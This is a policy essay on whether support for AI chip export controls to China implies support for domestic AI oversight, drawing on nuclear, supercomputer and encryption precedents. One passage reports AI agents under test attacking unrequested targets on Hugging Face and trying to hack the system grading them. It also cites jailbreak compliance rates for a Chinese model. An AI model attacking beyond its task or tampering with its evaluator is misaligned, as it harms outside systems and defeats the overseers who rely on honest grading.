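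Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, bases its case for chip controls mostly on repression and military power, but it also criticises Chinese models as unsafe. It cites US government tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Criminals and terrorists of any nationality could exploit a model that complies. A supporter of chip controls who shares this worry has to ask who checks that the American figure stays low, and at present no federal law requires anyone to check.

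Some of the thinking behind the export controls went beyond China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the present rules largely to two sources. One is "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the hardware. Researchers such as Sastry and Heim, who developed that idea, meant it to apply at home as well as abroad.

The strongest recent evidence of danger at home is an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions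 of dollars of damage. Amodei heads a competing company, and his forecast may be too gloomy. Still, the July attack came from an American company's software, and no export control would have prevented it.

Such incidents give a hawk who takes them seriously a reason to support domestic oversight, and having voted for chip controls does not strengthen that reason.

### Supercomputers and encryption

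Opponents of domestic oversight can counter the nuclear precedent with two others. The United States restricted exports of supercomputers during the Cold War and of strong encryption in the 1990s, but Americans could use both freely at home.

Supercomputers mattered to security because weapons designers used them to simulate nuclear explosions and intelligence agencies used them to break codes. In the 1960s the United States withheld powerful Control Data machines from France, an ally, to avoid helping it build a hydrogen bomb. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let the same company sell a Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service, because the Soviet armed forces might have used it. When India wanted a Cray computer in the 1980s to forecast the monsoon, American officials agreed only to a smaller model, with conditions on who could use it and for what.

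An American buyer needed no such permission. Oil companies and carmakers bought Crays, and a film company used one to animate the spaceships in *The Last Starfighter* (1984). The National Science Foundation began opening supercomputer centres for university researchers in 1985. These machines resembled AI chips much more than uranium did. Private companies built, owned and rented them, most of their uses were harmless, and officials rated them by the speed of their calculations.

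An exception to this domestic freedom came in the mid-1980s, when federal officials pressed universities to keep scientists from the Soviet bloc off the new machines. The universities objected to policing their own students and visitors. So even a control aimed only at a rival led officials to ask who was using computers inside the United States.

A supercomputer of 1985 was also harmless without a weapons programme. Anyone renting time on one had to supply the physics, the software and the expertise. A modern AI model supplies much of the expertise itself, and it can act on its own through other computers. The precedent is therefore strong if the concern is that an enemy army could use AI chips as fast calculators, but weak if it is what the finished models can do for an amateur.

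Encryption is a closer match on that point, because it helps whoever has it. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Americans could use keys of any length, but companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. The browser company Netscape made a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using spare time on ordinary computers. The same method would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long against a 128-bit key.

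The controls annoyed American companies and did little to stop foreigners from writing their own encryption. The government dropped most of them in January 2000.

Officials did try to regulate encryption at home. In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, a voluntary device that would have let the government hold copies of the keys. In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, asked Congress to require that police be able to unlock encrypted messages inside the United States, arguing that American kidnappers and drug dealers could use encryption as easily as foreign spies. The House Intelligence Committee approved such a requirement, but Congress never passed it.

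Parts of the government disagreed about encryption rules because they worried about different dangers. Export controls were enough for spying on foreign governments, but the FBI also wanted domestic rules because it worried about criminals of any nationality. The FBI lost, mainly because companies and civil liberties groups persuaded Congress that weaker encryption would leave everyone less safe.

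These cases show that export controls without domestic controls are neither incoherent nor unprecedented, but not that such a policy is right for AI. Supporters of export controls alone can cite the Cray supercomputer as a precedent, and their critics can cite plutonium. Which precedent fits better depends on what kind of danger AI poses.

### Domestic records for export enforcement

Someone worried only about China can still have reason to support some domestic rules, because chips in the United States do not always stay there. Similarly, the hawks of 1946 wanted a domestic government monopoly on atomic energy largely to stop atomic secrets from leaking abroad.

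In the smuggling case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, the chips passed through American warehouses, where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Far more chips may have reached China than earlier estimates suggested. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. A large cluster needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. The best-known estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips. The two figures cover different periods and may count different things, but the leak is very large even after a generous allowance for those differences.

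Nvidia knows who first bought a chip, but nobody has to report a later sale from one American company to another. A federal register of resales would help investigators find where a smuggled chip left the legal market. The AEC could never do the same for the uranium missing from NUMEC because the company kept poor records.

Some supporters of strict export controls might prefer the location tracking in Senator Cotton's bill, which would show where a chip is without requiring paperwork from its owner. But to keep smugglers from buying untracked chips in the United States, Congress would have to require tracking on every chip, including those in American data centres, and that would be a domestic security rule.

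The need for domestic records is clearer when foreign customers rent chips, because the chips never leave the United States. In June 2026 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, backed a bill to make American cloud companies identify their customers. He and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, want the companies to find out whether certain foreign entities are using data centres in the United States to train AI models. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) quotes Moolenaar describing the duty as "simply verifying the identity of their users".

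A cloud provider has to check everyone who rents enough chips to matter, not only customers who say they are foreign, because a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered in Delaware. It also has to know something about what those customers use the chips for, since the bill distinguishes training a model from other work. The idea started outside AI safety advocacy. On his last full day in office in January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identity rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies, because hackers were renting servers to attack American targets.

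Chip controls do nothing to stop the theft of model weights, which gives hawks a third reason to accept domestic rules. A supporter of those controls should want American developers to guard their weights well, and may not want to let each company set its own security standard.

Together these rules would amount to a register of large chip holdings, identity checks on large customers, and security standards for the most valuable models. None of them requires a company to ask permission before training a model or to show that the model is safe. The rules would still make a later licensing system easier to build, because officials would already know where the large clusters were and who was using them. Opponents of licensing may resist the records for that reason.

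### Slowing American developers and slowing China

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, connects the two kinds of control differently. He thinks a country can safely slow its own AI developers only if it is ahead, and that export controls are the best way to extend its lead.

Amodei set out the reasoning in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. One law can bind all American companies, so none of them loses ground to another by being careful, but no such law covers both the United States and China. If the two countries are level, each has strong reason to keep going, and Amodei accepted that China would pull ahead if the United States slowed down alone. But if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months on safety and still lead by eighteen months. Going faster could widen the American lead, but it would use up the time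 needed for care, so Amodei preferred to hold China back.

Amodei has since asked for much more domestic oversight and much tighter export controls. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for compulsory tests of models above a compute threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that failed. In September he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks.

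In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November a legal speed limit under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter post *AI* that the plan would also let a government agency stop a company from training a model, even one meant only for internal use, and calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei had considered limiting the compute that companies use for research, but he now prefers limits based on what a model can do, because they reward a company for making its models safer. His plan therefore includes domestic limits on models as well as restrictions on chips abroad.

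The Rhodium Group has estimated how much different policies would widen the American lead in compute. It compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, wherever it is. In a transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In a strict scenario, the government stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. In both scenarios, the result for 2030 depends heavily on how many good chips China can make.

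| Scenario | American lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

We can roughly convert these ratios into time by assuming that compute in both countries doubles every nine months, as the world's total has done recently. With a seventh of America's compute, China would need about 25 months to reach America's present level, and with a twelfth it would need about 32. Strict enforcement would therefore add about seven months to the lead in 2027. In 2030 it would add about sixteen months if Chinese chipmaking grew slowly and seven if it grew fast.

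The lead in models would grow by less than the lead in compute. By the same calculation, a sixfold advantage in compute should give a lead of almost two years, yet in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead in models at "at least several months". Chinese companies make up much of the difference with good engineers and, Anthropic says, by copying American models. If the extra compute helps no more than the existing advantage does, adding seven months to the lead in compute would add perhaps two months to the lead in models. Anthropic hopes that stopping the copying as well could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But on the evidence so far, stricter chip controls alone would allow time for about one of Amodei's waiting periods.

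Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle rather than either scenario, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and different advisers gain and lose influence. Amodei's bargain is weakest in that case, since American companies might accept limits in return for export controls that Washington then failed to enforce.

Many safety rules would not need the extra lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws proposed so far would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training. A country that could train a model ten times as large as its rival's could then train one about 9.8 times as large. This estimate seems right for tests, reports and security standards, but it does not apply to deliberate delays. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a good part of a lead of several months, and the losses would add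 up if every new generation of models had to wait.

Slowing American developers might also slow China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have less to draw on. Domestic limits would then depend less on chip controls than Amodei believes. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress by itself, starts from the claim that no other country can produce a frontier model. If that is true, the fear that China would overtake a cautious America is exaggerated. The argument supports a short delay better than a long one, because a company close behind the leader can keep advancing by itself after the leader stops.

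In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that AI systems may escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. The contradiction is not complete, because Amodei does say that Chinese developers would run the risks American companies are trying to avoid. Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or the American AI industry before the lead became permanent.

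The last part of Amodei's plan is cooperation with China, which strict chip controls may make less likely. China's government rejected the September essay, and *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, quotes an analyst who called the essay's treatment of China "hostile". Anthropic, however, believes China will negotiate more seriously if it is well behind. The Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons only after it had roughly caught up, which is some evidence against this view, though one case cannot settle the question.

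Even if Amodei is right about everything, his argument mainly gives people who already want limits at home a reason to support export controls. It doesn't commit a hawk who supports export controls to accepting domestic limits, because the hawk may not want to give up any of the lead for safety.

Supporting chip export controls does, however, weaken the hawks' usual objection to domestic rules, that the United States cannot spare the time while China is close behind. The better the controls work, the less true this becomes. Someone who says that the controls have left China far behind, and also that a month of testing would let China win, has to give up one claim or explain why such a large lead doesn't leave time for the testing.

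### Where people stand in December 2026

Representative Guthrie is probably the clearest example in Congress of support for chip export controls without domestic rules. In 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which he chairs, wrote a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. The House passed it as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Moolenaar also voted for the bill, but a vote on a whole budget is weak evidence of his view of one provision, and his cloud bill shows that he will accept a domestic duty if it is aimed at China.

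Treasury Secretary Bessent takes a similar position within the administration, combining the strict export rule of November 2026 with the idea of an industry-run body for American developers.

Senator Hawley, a China hawk, wants both to restrict AI trade with China and to oversee AI at home. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, and eight months later he and Senator Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of American models. Representative Khanna, on the left of the Democratic Party, also supports chip controls and wants a federal agency modelled on nuclear regulation. He and Hawley disagree about most things, but both see AI as a danger at home as well as abroad.

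Amodei belongs with them, but he uses different comparisons for foreign and domestic policy. When he writes about foreign policy, he compares AI with nuclear weapons and says it may matter even more. When he writes about regulation at home, he compares it with cars, aircraft and medicines, and he wants an agency like the one that certifies aircraft. He says the most powerful systems may one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which might call for harsher rules, but he does not want to write those rules yet. A critic could fairly ask why he compares the same technology to nuclear weapons when China has it and to aircraft when an American company does. His best answer is that an enemy army and a careless manufacturer are different problems, which is also the best answer for hawks who want no domestic rules.

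David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, wants both looser chip export controls and less domestic oversight. As the White House's AI adviser in 2025, he supported dropping the Biden administration's framework for chip exports and defended renewed sales of the H20 to China. According to Axios, he dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. He has also described the fall of Jensen Huang as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, according to Rhodium Group.

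The charge has some merit, because large companies can pay for auditors and resident inspectors more easily than small ones, and Anthropic would gain if chip controls held back its Chinese competitors. But capture usually means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, and Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. On the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a larger competitor, also called for limits on AI's capabilities, but according to Parekh they proposed no role for government in enforcing them. If the main purpose of Amodei's plan were to protect established companies, a voluntary promise among those companies would have been easier to ask for.

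Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, hawkish China analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued in The National Interest that the 1954 Act let private companies develop nuclear technology under a single federal regulator. They conclude that a country facing a powerful rival needs clear, central rules that encourage commerce. They treat domestic regulation as part of competing with China, which few other hawks do.

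This account of the Atomic Energy Act is accurate but generous. The Act also required a licence for every reactor, and the Atomic Energy Commission's duty to encourage the industry worked so badly that Congress ended it in 1974.

A single regulator appeals today partly because it could replace state laws. Nuclear history offers some support for this. When Minnesota tried to set stricter limits than the AEC's on radioactive releases from a power station, a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that only the federal government could set them, and the Supreme Court agreed the next year. But the AEC had its own limits and had licensed the plant, whereas Guthrie's ten-year ban would have removed the states' AI laws without replacing them with any federal standard or licence. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Senators are already preparing a broad AI bill. The Democrats,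 who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, will have to choose between these approaches and then persuade President Trump to sign the result.
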